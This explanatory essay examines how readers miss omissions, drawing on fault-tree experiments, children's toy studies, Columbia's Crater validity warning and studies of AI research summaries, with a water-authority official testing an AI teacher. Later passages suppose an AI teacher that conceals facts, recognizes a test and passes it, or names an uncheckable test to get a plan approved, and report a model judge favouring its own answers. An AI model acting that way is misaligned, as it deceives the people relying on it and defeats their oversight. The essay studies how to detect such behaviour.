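The simulations don't show whether any of this would work, because the learner in them never asks questions. The simulated teacher also has an explicit table, but a language model may have nothing like one. The costs the model gives when asked may not be the ones that shaped its lesson.

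Even an accurate table covers only the possibilities someone put in it. Ham and colleagues' model fixes the list of possibilities in advance, and the learner starts out knowing the whole list. But the official had never considered a shared power supply, and a teacher that had not seen the wiring plans would have no entry for it to disclose.

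## A fault tree and a toy: whether learners notice what is missing

People who receive an incomplete explanation seldom notice how much it leaves out, even when they know the subject well. In a well-known experiment about why cars fail to start, professional mechanics underestimated how much was missing. Six-year-olds in another experiment noticed a teacher's omission and rated the teacher lower for it, but they had the advantage of already knowing everything the toy in front of them could do. The official at the water authority doesn't have that advantage with the new reservoir schedule. She might have it with an older schedule, which would give her a way to test her AI teacher.

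### A car that won't start

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how something could go wrong. It starts from the unwanted event and branches into possible causes. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein gave college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start, in an experiment first published in 1978 and described in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

The full diagram had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. It also had a last category, "all other problems". Ninety-three students saw this version and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each category would cause. Another 55 students saw a diagram with three of the six main branches missing. The version shown to 29 of them left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and the version shown to the other 26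 left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems.

Cars break down for these reasons whether or not a diagram lists them. Students who noticed that the ignition was missing should have counted ignition failures under "all other problems", so that category should have grown a lot. It grew much less than that. The researchers repeated the experiment with mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, and the category again grew much less than it should have.

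| Who judged, and what was missing | "All other problems", full diagram | "All other problems", shortened diagram | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column adds together what people with the full diagram gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems".

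Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gap as the students, but their figures show the mechanics doing a little better than that. With the same three branches missing, the students moved about 16% of the missing share into "all other problems" and the mechanics moved about 41%. Only 13 mechanics saw the full diagram and 16 saw the shortened one, so chance may explain some of the difference. But a later paper on this error, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject made a smaller error but still made it.

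The instructions had even warned everyone that the categories were probably incomplete. The warning was the same for both versions of the diagram, so no one could tell from it how much was missing. An AI teacher that ends every lesson by saying it has simplified things gives the same kind of warning.

In the first experiment, the students only divided 100 failures among the categories, whereas the official has to judge how likely a flood is. A follow-up study, closer to the official's problem, found that people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

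More encouragingly, the amount of detail in a branch made little difference. People could estimate how troublesome a branch would look in full detail even when the diagram only mentioned it, so the floodgate lesson might have needed only one more line, mentioning the power supply. But people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. A teacher could make the gates' own faults look more important by splitting them into two branches.

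Longer lists can also frighten people. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends a nuclear waste burial site by listing every way radioactivity could escape and explaining why each is improbable. The audience may leave thinking they had no idea so many things could go wrong. An official who asks an AI teacher for every known failure mode could reject a sound plan for the same reason.

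### Why the missing causes stayed missing

The students may not have forgotten the ignition. Perhaps they trusted whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes, in which case it was reasonable to guess that the "other" category was small. Or they may have remembered the missing causes and put them under other branches. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter could count as a starting problem, but someone whose diagram has no starting branch might put it under "battery".

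Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these two explanations, which they called credibility and ambiguity, against a third, availability. Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They varied how credible the story behind the diagram was, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how people sorted causes into categories. Poor availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to the error wherever the categories overlapped. Credibility explained none of the error, although people had clear expectations about what a credible diagram looks like.

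If the missing causes simply don't come to mind, people need help thinking of them, whereas telling them to be more suspicious of the diagram might have been enough if trust had been the cause. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo had tried this kind of help with managers in 1988. The managers made the same error as the students and mechanics, but the error shrank when they generated further causes themselves.

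Managers can draw on their experience of the business when they do this. The official could write down landslides, sabotage and a jammed gate, but might not think of the electricity. People who draw up fault trees have the same difficulty. Slovic and colleagues list several ways experts overlook routes to disaster, including missing a common cause like the shared power supply. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the electrical cables for the reactor's safety systems ran too close together, so one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems for the core.

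Experience can even make the gap harder to see. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people living on flood plains treated recent floods as the worst they needed to worry about. An official with 20 years of records in which the two gates never failed together could easily assume they never will.

She could add a line for "anything else" to her own calculation without knowing what belongs there. The lesson leaves out a yearly risk of about 0.005. If she allowed for 16% of that, as the students did for the missing branches, her total would be about 0.0009, just under her limit of 0.001, and she would still approve the plan. If she allowed for 41%, as the mechanics did, her total would be about 0.0021 and she would refuse it. The experiment measured shares of failures, not yearly risks, so these figures only give a sense of scale. They suggest that an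 allowance can be much too small and still prevent the mistake. But she would make the same allowance for a schedule whose gates had separate power supplies, and would refuse that one too.

### Half the arguments about a school

The people with the shortened diagrams had a category for what was missing, but the 1,261 participants in *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) did not. They read about a school whose local water source was drying up. The school could merge with another in a wetter area, or stay put and hope for rain. A control group read seven points, including arguments for both choices and a neutral statement. The rest read only the arguments for merging or only those for staying separate.

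The one-sided readers thought they had about as much of the relevant information as the control group thought it had, and they felt just as competent to decide. *Lack of information doesn't discourage confident decisions* (Reynolds, 2024) reports that they were also similarly confident in their decisions. They expected most people to agree with them (68% among those who had read the case for merging, 65% among those who had read the case against it, and 62% in the control group). Gehlbach and colleagues call this feeling of knowing enough the illusion of information adequacy.

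The readers had a clue that something was missing, because an article that lists only the advantages of a merger is visibly one-sided and anyone might wonder about the disadvantages. The official has no such clue, because a lesson about floodgates that omits the power supply doesn't look one-sided.

Half of the participants then read the arguments they had not yet seen. Most of the one-sided readers kept their first recommendation, including 64% of those who had started with the case for merging and 68% of those who had started with the case against. Yet the researchers could not distinguish either group's overall recommendations from the control group's. These two results are compatible. According to Popular Science's *Why people insist they’re correct without all the facts*, about 55% of the control group favoured a merger. If, for example, 90% of the people who had read only the case for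 merging favoured it at first, and the 36% who changed their minds all turned against it, 54% would still be in favour.

So people did tend to change their minds once they had the missing arguments, at least in a dispute about an imaginary school they had no stake in. Reynolds cautions that the result may not extend to issues people feel strongly about. It suggests that the hard part for the official is finding out about the power supply, and that she would probably change her mind if she did.

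### Children who knew the whole toy

The toy experiments, by contrast, involve someone who knows what the teacher has left out. In the first experiment in *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014), children aged six and seven played with a toy until they had discovered everything it did. One group's toy had a wind-up mechanism, lights, a spinning globe and music. The other group's toy looked almost the same, but only the wind-up mechanism worked. A puppet teacher then gave a puppet student the same lesson in both cases, demonstrating only the wind-up mechanism.

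The children rated how helpful the teacher had been on a 20-point scale. Those who knew about the other three functions gave much lower ratings, although everything the teacher had shown was true.

In a second experiment, the teacher then presented a new toy with four functions and again demonstrated only one. Children who had caught the teacher leaving things out about a toy they already knew explored the new toy much more thoroughly than children who had seen a complete lesson.

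Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, repeated the rating experiment with videos, and with Elmo from *Sesame Street* as the student. Each child now rated two teachers, one who gave a complete lesson and one who left out three of the toy's four functions. The 28 six- and seven-year-olds gave the first teacher an average of 15.3 out of 20 and the second 8.3. Most of those who explained their ratings mentioned the missing functions. One said, "he only showed him one thing but there were four things".

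Children of four and five had more trouble. They also knew what each toy did, because they had watched someone discover its functions, but they rated the incomplete teacher lower only if they had seen the complete one first. The 32 children who saw the incomplete teacher first gave both teachers about the same rating. Seeing a teacher who was helpful in another way, by naming household objects correctly, made no difference. But when Gweon and Asaba showed 32 four-year-olds both lessons and asked which teacher had done better, 72% chose the complete one.

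Gweon suggests in Stanford News' *Stanford scholars analyze children’s ability to detect ‘sins of omission’* that young children may think a "helpful" teacher is one who is nice, fun or smart until they have seen a complete lesson. Adults who assess AI teachers could make a similar mistake if they reward a lesson for being clear and friendly.

### When the lesson is all the child has

When children didn't already know the toy, an incomplete lesson had the opposite effect. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers at a science museum a toy made of coloured pipes. Pulling a yellow tube made it squeak. The toy also had a hidden light, a pad that played music and a mirror inside a tube, which the children had to find for themselves.

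The adult introduced the toy in one of four ways. For some children, she clearly knew the toy and showed them how to make it squeak. For others she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw her make the toy squeak apparently by accident, and a fourth got no demonstration. She then told every child to play and try to figure out how the toy worked.

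| What the child saw | Average time playing | Kinds of action tried | Hidden functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete-looking lesson | 119 s | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| The same lesson, interrupted | 180 s | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| A squeak, apparently by accident | 133 s | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 s | 6.2 | 1.15 |

The children who had the proper lesson found the fewest hidden functions. They spent 68% of their playing time on the squeaker, compared with 53% after the interrupted lesson and 38% after the accident. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the children responded sensibly. Like the students who took a teacher's marks for the corners of the rectangle, the children assumed that a helpful adult had shown them everything.

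In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson for another child, but not after overhearing one for an adult. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that a child can expect another child to know about as much as she does, and so to need the same lesson. A summary written for the dam's engineers might likewise skip the power supply, because they all know about it already.

Trust seems to have mattered a lot in the toy experiment but not at all in Russo and Kolzow's. One likely reason is that adults already know something about cars, so their main difficulty was recalling it. The children knew only what the adult did with the toy. The official is in much the same position when she is told about a schedule she has never seen.

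The interruption and the warning on the fault tree both indicated that there might be more to find, but only the interruption was followed by a thorough search. The children could push and pull at the toy, while the students could search only their memories. A teacher's admission that its lesson is unfinished may be most useful to a learner who can go and look at the gates.

### Testing the teacher on a plan the learner knows

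The six-year-olds had just discovered all of the toy's functions, and in Gweon and Asaba's version the experimenter asked them before the lesson how many things the toy did. They therefore started with a complete count and only had to compare the lesson with it. A mechanic, by contrast, has known for years that ignitions fail but still has to think of it at the right moment.

The official can put herself in the same position by testing the AI teacher on a plan that she fully understands. Suppose the authority once refused a schedule because silt had filled a fifth of the lower reservoir, so it could hold back less storm water than it was designed to. She gives the teacher the documents from that time and asks for a lesson on whether to approve the schedule. If the lesson uses the reservoir's design figures and doesn't mention the silt, the teacher has left out the fact that decided the case.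 She should then treat its lesson on the new schedule as the children treated the second toy, and look for what it left out.

The experiments suggest how to run such a test. She should write down what decided the old case before she reads the lesson, because reviewers of all kinds are bad at noticing what is missing without a list. A complete account of the old plan would give her something to compare the lesson with, as it did for the four-year-olds. She should also ask for the same length, with the same decision at stake, as she will for the new plan, because a teacher that mentions the silt in 20 pages may leave it out of a single page.

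The official should mark the teacher down only for decisive omissions. MIT News' *The whole truth* describes another study by Gweon and Laura Schulz, in which children preferred teachers who didn't spend time on things the children already knew or could have worked out. A test that rewarded completeness for its own sake would favour teachers that mention the silt among 50 harmless details, where it is easy to miss.

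### Why a good record may not carry over

She learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. If the teacher explains 20 old plans without a decisive omission, such omissions could still occur in up to 14% of similar lessons (at 95% confidence). Getting that figure down to 1% would take about 300 such explanations, and few water authorities have that many plans that anyone understands completely.

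Even 300 successes would be evidence only about plans like those 300, which she fully understands and which are mostly simpler than the new schedule. An honest teacher can fit everything important about a simpler plan into a short lesson, but it has to leave out far more about the new schedule.

The value of a good record also depends on why a teacher leaves things out. Carelessness is the easiest cause to catch, because a teacher that regularly underrates rare but serious faults will probably do so with old plans too, and the test has a fair chance of exposing it. Ignorance is harder to catch with this test. People understand an old plan partly because someone has documented it well, so the teacher has good documents during the test, but the file it later receives on the new schedule may lack the wiring plans.

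A teacher that conceals things could pass every time. It has no motive to hide the silt when the authority made its decision years ago, and it may also recognize the exercise as a test. Using a famous case wouldn't prove much either. A teacher asked about Tous Dam could mention the power cut because it had read about the disaster, and still be no more likely to ask how the gates at the new site get electricity.

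The toy experiments can't show how well a teacher's past lessons predict its later ones, because the researchers scripted the puppet to leave things out both times. Children who grew suspicious were therefore bound to be right. Melissa Koenig, a psychologist who was not involved in the 2014 study, told MIT News that it left open whether children can distinguish a teacher who doesn't know something from one who means to mislead. The official would also want to know which kind of teacher is involved, since they could give the wiring plans to an ignorant one but would need to replace a deceptive one.

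The official could have someone else do part of the testing. In the toy experiments, the lesson was for the puppet student, and the child who judged it already knew the toy. The authority could do the same with a plan that is too complicated for the official but that one of its engineers knows thoroughly. The AI would teach the official the plan while the engineer noted what the lesson left out. This would test the AI on a plan about as hard as the new one, with a learner who depends on the lesson. The engineer would still have to know about the feature that mattered, and might not if the plan involved another department's equipment.

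## The Columbia damage model: a validity limit that was known and did not change the decision

Asking an AI teacher where its model stops being valid takes less work than testing the model on old plans. In January 2003, engineers studying damage to the space shuttle Columbia correctly stated, in numbers, where their model stopped being valid. NASA's decision stayed the same, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. That limit concerned the heat-resistant tiles under the wing, but the fatal hole was in the wing's front edge, where the engineers relied on a different calculation.

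### What Crater calculated

About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on 16 January, a block of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. To estimate the damage to the tiles, engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, used an equation called Crater. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives it as

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × τ^(1/6)).

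p is how deep the debris digs into a tile. The debris has length L, diameter d and density ρ, and V is the part of its speed straight into the tile. V* is the speed the debris needs to break the tile's coating. S is the tile's strength, and τ is its density.

Engineers wrote the original Crater equation in 1966 for tiny meteoroids and later adapted it to the shuttle. They compared its predictions with tests in which small pieces of ice and foam hit single tiles. The largest piece was 3 cubic inches, slightly bigger than a golf ball, because they didn't believe anything bigger could hit the shuttle. Within these limits, Crater tended to predict more damage than the tests produced, so engineers called it conservative.

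The Board compared Columbia's foam with the ranges for which engineers had validated the model:

| Feature | Validated range | Columbia's foam | Within range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1–20 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1–3 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 | Yes |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4–2.0 | 6 | No |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 | No |

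During the flight, Boeing's engineers thought the block might be as large as 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. The Board later estimated 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the volume. The block's width was only three times the limit, so a teacher could make the violation look mild by reporting width instead of volume.

### How the warning got lost

The engineers reported the problem. Their briefing slides, *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), compare 1,920 cubic inches with 3. But the comparison is the last line of a slide headlined "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The concluding slide doesn't mention it. According to that slide, Columbia could return safely even with significant tile damage if one remaining analysis of the heating turned out well.

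On the morning of 24 January, the engineers presented their findings to Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the flight, and to many of their colleagues. The engineers stressed that they were using Crater far outside its test data and that nobody knew exactly where the foam had hit. Some who attended later told the Board that management had focused on the answer rather than these uncertainties.

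An hour later, McCormack summarized the briefing for the mission managers without the slides. He described Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool" and said there was a lot of uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. He did not tell them that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests. The official minutes of the meeting don't mention the debris.

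McCormack passed on some uncertainty, but only about what to put into the equation. A manager could reasonably have assumed that the engineers had dealt with this by trying several sizes and angles, as they had. The warning that Crater might be wrong even with the right size and angle was lost. The Board considers this kind of loss common, because people abbreviate and simplify information as they pass it up a hierarchy.

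### Why the engineers discounted the result

Crater predicted serious damage. At one possible point of impact, it predicted a hole 4.7 inches deep in tiles less than 3 inches thick, which would have exposed the wing's aluminium structure to the heat of re-entry. The engineers expected less damage because Crater had overestimated damage in the tests and did not account for a dense layer at the bottom of each tile, which they thought would stop the foam.

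But the evidence that Crater overestimated damage came from the same tests with small pieces. If those tests couldn't support a prediction about a block 640 times larger, they couldn't justify lowering it either. The Board found that the engineers had no theory or experiment to back their assumption that the foam would stop at the dense layer.

The next slide in the briefing even contained a hint that the correction might be wrong. On a flight in 1992, a piece of foam that the engineers thought was about as large as Columbia's had left a gouge half an inch deep. For their estimate of the conditions on that flight, Crater gave 0.53 inches, which is hardly an exaggeration. (They may have chosen the estimate to fit the damage, so this is weak evidence.)

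That slide also shows how much the prediction depended on guesswork. In the tests, the speed needed to break the coating fell from 542 feet per second for the smallest pieces to 208 for the largest. Parker and colleagues extended the trend to 33 feet per second for Columbia's foam. When they doubled that figure, the predicted depth fell from 3.4 inches to 2.5, enough to change whether the foam was predicted to go through some of the tiles.

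A model's answer outside its tested range should count as "unknown", whether it is alarming or reassuring. The engineers seem to have understood this, because they asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. NASA staff approached the Defense Department, but the chair of the mission's management team stopped the effort, and NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes. The engineers then learned that they had to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures, which was hard to do without already having them. The Board describes a rescue or repair that might have saved the crew if NASA had found the damage in time.

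### The front edge of the wing

The front edge was made of panels of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. The engineers used an equation similar to Crater for these panels, which others had checked in 1984 against cylinders of ice less than an inch wide. The engineers noted on one of their slides that no data existed on foam hitting a panel.

This equation also predicted alarming damage. The panels were 0.233 inches thick, and the predicted depth was 0.237 inches for an impact at 15 degrees and 0.287 inches at 20 degrees. Only one of the 15 impacts the engineers considered was on the front edge. It was at 21 degrees, and the equation predicted that the foam would go through the panel. But foam is softer than ice, so Parker and colleagues concluded that 21 degrees was not a problem.

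Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody analysed the panels further. McCormack told the managers he saw no issue if the foam had hit the panels. Sally Ride, a former astronaut who served on the Board, said at a press briefing published by SpaceRef that there had been "very little discussion" of them.

So the managers could have understood the warning about 1,920 cubic inches and still known nothing about the weakest part of the analysis. The warning might have helped anyway, because a manager who no longer trusted the tile calculation would have had a reason to approve the pictures, and pictures can show a hole in a panel as well as in a tile.

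After the accident, investigators fired foam at real panels. CBS News reported that in one test, a block of about 1½ pounds left a crack at least 3 inches long. In July 2003, investigators fired a similar block with about the same energy at a different panel. They aimed closer to the middle and turned the block so that most of one edge struck at once, which made a hole about 16 inches across. The size, density and speed of the foam were much the same in both tests, so checking those three features would not have distinguished the crack from the hole.

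### How to check a validity limit

NASA now has rules that might have kept the warning from disappearing. Its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which draws on the lessons of Columbia, defines a model's "domain of validation" as the region of inputs for which its results compare well with reality or an accepted substitute. Anyone who uses the model outside this region must attach a warning that states the limit, says how far the case exceeds it, and assesses how that affects the results. The standard binds only the NASA programmes that adopt it, and they can get approval to change its requirements.

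The simplest way to check whether a case is inside the region is to compare each feature with its tested range, as in the table above. This can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose the official at the water authority also receives a model that predicts how far a storm will raise the water. The authority has tested it on past storms, which brought an average of 100 mm of rain, with a standard deviation of 30 mm. When they arrived, the reservoirs were on average 70% full, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Operators used to keep the water low in the stormy season, so the reservoirs were fullest when the storms were lightest, and the correlation between reservoir level and rainfall is −0.9.

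Under the new schedule, a storm of 130 mm could arrive when the reservoirs are 80% full. Each number is only one standard deviation above its average, and the records include higher values of both. To check the combination, the official can calculate its distance from the past storms:

D = √[(a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²)].

Here a and b are the numbers of standard deviations by which the two features differ from their averages, r is the correlation, and D is what statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance. For the new case, a = 1, b = 1 and r = −0.9, so D is about 4.5. If the reservoirs were equally full but the storm were a light one of 70 mm, b would be −1 and D would be about 1.0. If past storms followed a bell curve in both features, about one in 22,000 would have a D at least as large as the new case's. The model may still be right about the new case, but the tests give the official almost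 no reason to think so.

### A missing feature has no range

Neither check would have found the shared power supply, because both use only the features in the records and give the same result for any two plans with the same recorded values. Suppose the authority has opened each gate 1,000 times to measure how often it fails, always with the power on. Since the power never varied, nobody had a reason to record it. The new schedule uses the same gates, so it passes the range check, and its distance from the tests is the same whether or not the gates share a supply.

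A condition is easy to leave out of a model when it stays the same in every test. Crater was tested on single tiles, while the shuttle's tiles sit side by side in large groups, and the equation has no term for the difference. The engineers did know that Crater left out the dense layer at the bottom of the tiles, but they took this as a reason to worry less because it made the prediction look too pessimistic.

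NASA requires modellers to record their assumptions and simplifications, along with the consequences, and recommends recording which parts of a model they have not validated. These records could expose an omission that a range would not. But NASA also recommends limiting a model to the interactions that matter for its intended use, which is sensible but relies on someone's judgment of what matters.

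### Three ways to state a limit

The form in which the official asks for a validity limit therefore affects what she can learn from it. A numerical range is the easiest for the teacher to supply, because it needs only the test records. For example, the teacher might tell her that the flood risk estimate is reliable for gates that fail in 0.5% to 2% of years. She can check this in a minute, but it won't prompt her to examine the power supply.

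A list of what the model holds constant can be more useful. If it included "The gates have independent power supplies", she would know exactly what to check. But the teacher can write that line only if it thinks of the power supply. A teacher that never saw the wiring plans might write only the vaguer "The gates fail independently".

The list is more useful if the teacher also says how wrong each assumption would have to be to change the decision. The official's limit is a flood risk of 0.001 a year, and the lesson already accounts for 0.0001. So the plan is unacceptable if any single fault that stops both gates has a yearly probability above about 0.0009, or once in 1,100 years. The teacher can calculate this without knowing whether such a fault exists. Few power supplies are that reliable, so an engineer who read this figure would probably ask about them.

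The official could also ask what observation would prove the model wrong. The teacher might answer that she should discard the flood-risk estimate if one fault ever stops both gates. This test covers causes neither of them has thought of, such as a shared control program. It is harder for the teacher, which has to work out what would happen in the real world if its assumptions were false.

It also demands more of the official, because someone has to look. Waiting for the power supply to fail would be useless, since that happens only once in 200 years on average, so she needs a test she can run before she decides. The staff could list everything the first gate needs to open, switch off or disconnect each item in turn, and see whether the second gate still works. They would test the power supply even if they didn't suspect it, because listing what a gate needs is much easier than guessing what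 a lesson has left out.

A teacher that wants the plan approved could name an observation that will never occur, or one that nobody can make in time. So the official should ask for a test she can run herself, and have someone who knows the gates confirm that a shared fault would make the test fail.

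## AI summaries of research: whether AI teachers pass on the limits they were given

Language models often leave out limits when they summarize research, as the manager did with the Columbia engineers' warning. Researchers can measure how often this happens by comparing summaries with their sources, but a learner who has only the summary can't check what is missing.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek, with the abstracts and articles they summarized. It looked for three ways a summary can claim more than its source.

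The most common change was to turn a finding about particular people into a general statement. One trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide worked better than a placebo in young people at either of two weekly doses over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. Other summaries changed the tense from past to present. A study reported that drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The third change was to turn description into advice. One abstract said its findings had implications for government communicators, and Claude 2 wrote that communicators "should consider" more formal designs.

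Peters and Chin-Yee counted both the dose and duration missing from the first summary, which a doctor might need, and the change of tense in the second, which looks harmless. They did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claim or whether it would change anyone's decision, so their figures don't measure how often summaries left out something decisive. They could also have missed a summary that kept the past tense but left out a side effect.

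The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one of the three kinds of broad conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts themselves contained one.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The last three models exceeded the abstracts' own 20% by 26 to 73 percentage points. No Claude model exceeded it by more than 20 points.

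Asking for accuracy usually made broad conclusions more likely. Across the models that received the instruction, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one.

Specialists did better than the models at summarizing 100 full medical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in those the specialists had written for the journal *NEJM Journal Watch*. These specialists write for other doctors, and a university press office might have done worse than they did.

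A follow-up survey, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests one cause. Language models rated general statements about research findings as broader and more credible than laypeople or scientists did, so they may barely distinguish what a study found from what is true in general.

In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) argue that the conditions under which a finding holds are part of the finding, so removing them changes the claim. They worry most about good summaries that people later reuse for another purpose, as the official would if she relied on a lesson meant for the reservoir staff. They propose linking each claim to the passage that supports it, so that a reader can recover what the summary left out. Someone still has to follow the links, since in a test of 14 models that they cite, over 94% of the links worked but the sources supported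 only 39–77% of the claims.

### Newer systems

All ten models in the 2025 study are now out of date. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines a similar problem in seven newer systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

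Every system reached that level in at least 22% of its conclusions on each of four sets of questions, and Gemini Deep Research did so in 85–93%. These rates are rough, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's "misleading" verdicts. They also measure something different from the 2025 figures, so the two can't be compared to see whether models have improved. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports a more favourable result. It compared 300-word summaries of medical guidance on knee rehabilitation, using GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0, but it did not use Peters and Chin-Yee's measure either.

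Singha Roy and colleagues repeatedly found claims that combined results nobody had tested together. One report claimed that three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run would together keep even huge models fast, but the evidence covered each technique only on its own. The floodgate lesson combined the two gates' risks in the same way.

The systems often cited documents they had not read. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The researchers tried giving each model the full documents, instructions to match its claims to the evidence, or both. The table gives the share of conclusions that were materially misleading.

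| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

Asking the models to be careful helped here. The models in the 2025 study were also given the text, so the difference in results probably comes from newer models or better instructions.

### Asking about one claim at a time

A model may recognize a limit and still leave it out of an ordinary answer. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions, all taken from papers too new for the models to have seen. When GPT-6-Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly said no 98% of the time. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8% of the time, and it usually described most of the work as already done in earlier papers. Among 22 models, the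 more capable ones tended to have a larger gap between their yes-or-no answers and their ordinary ones.

In another test, three models made 138 false claims that a paper came close to answering a question. Zyskind then had them check each paper separately, with its full text where available. They rejected 120 of the false claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

When six AI systems worked from the same papers, 52% of their ordinary answers made it clear that a question was still open. Telling the systems to state their verdict first raised this to only 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly settled. Assembling the answer from the separate verdict and paper checks raised it to 92%.

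The official could do the same with the floodgate lesson. She would give a fresh session each claim and the authority's documents, and ask whether the documents establish the claim. The test records cover each gate separately, so the answer should be no for the claim that "both gates fail once in 10,000 years", even if no document mentions the power supply.

She could also test whether the lesson depends on a particular fact. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in a source, leaves the summary as it is, and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. If the probability hardly changes, the summary probably omits that fact. The method is still weak. After a correction for harmless rewording, it scored 0.59–0.62 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

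A cruder version might work better for the official. An engineer could give the teacher two versions of the file, one in which the gates share a power supply and one in which they don't, and ask for a lesson on each. If the lessons match, the official can't learn from either one which kind of site she has. The engineer would have to choose which facts to change, but could go through every fact in turn, without suspecting any particular one beforehand.

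*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) automates that choice for hospital records. Its software learns which facts matter from summaries that clinicians wrote before AI summaries became common, then looks for such facts that are in the record but missing from the new summary. A water authority with enough old safety reports from its engineers could use them in a similar way.

### When the teacher's own information is incomplete

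These checks need a source that states the limit or at least shows that a claim lacks support. But *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) cites an estimate that 27% of biomedical papers discuss no limitations. When a source gives no sign of a limit, an AI teacher needs a different ability, which is to notice that its own information is incomplete.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested this with 50 health conversations, deleting the second half of the user's final message. A good reply would point out the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question. The first column shows how often each model gave an inappropriately confident answer, as judged by GPT-5.5 alone. The second column uses three judges for each model, none from the company that made that model.

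| Model | GPT-5.5 as judge | Judges from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 came second when it graded itself and third when others did. It graded every model leniently, which explains part of the difference. After allowing for that, Afrasyab estimates that it still favoured its own answers by about 10 percentage points, although with 50 prompts this could be chance. The AI judges may also have been too lenient as a group. On a sample of 50 answers, GPT-5.5 approved 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%.

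Many of the gaps were easy to see, since 24 of the 33 prompts behind that sample broke off in the middle of a word. Another problem was that 14 of the 33 could still be answered from what remained. The official's lesson doesn't break off anywhere, so the more relevant cases are shortened messages that still read as complete. In one, a user who had given birth six weeks earlier asked for a three-month plan for mild postpartum depression, and GPT-5.5 wrote the whole plan without asking for more information. Whether that was wrong is debatable. Afrasyab recommends that future tests remove one important medical fact and keep the message fluent, which would be much closer to a reservoir file without its wiring plans.

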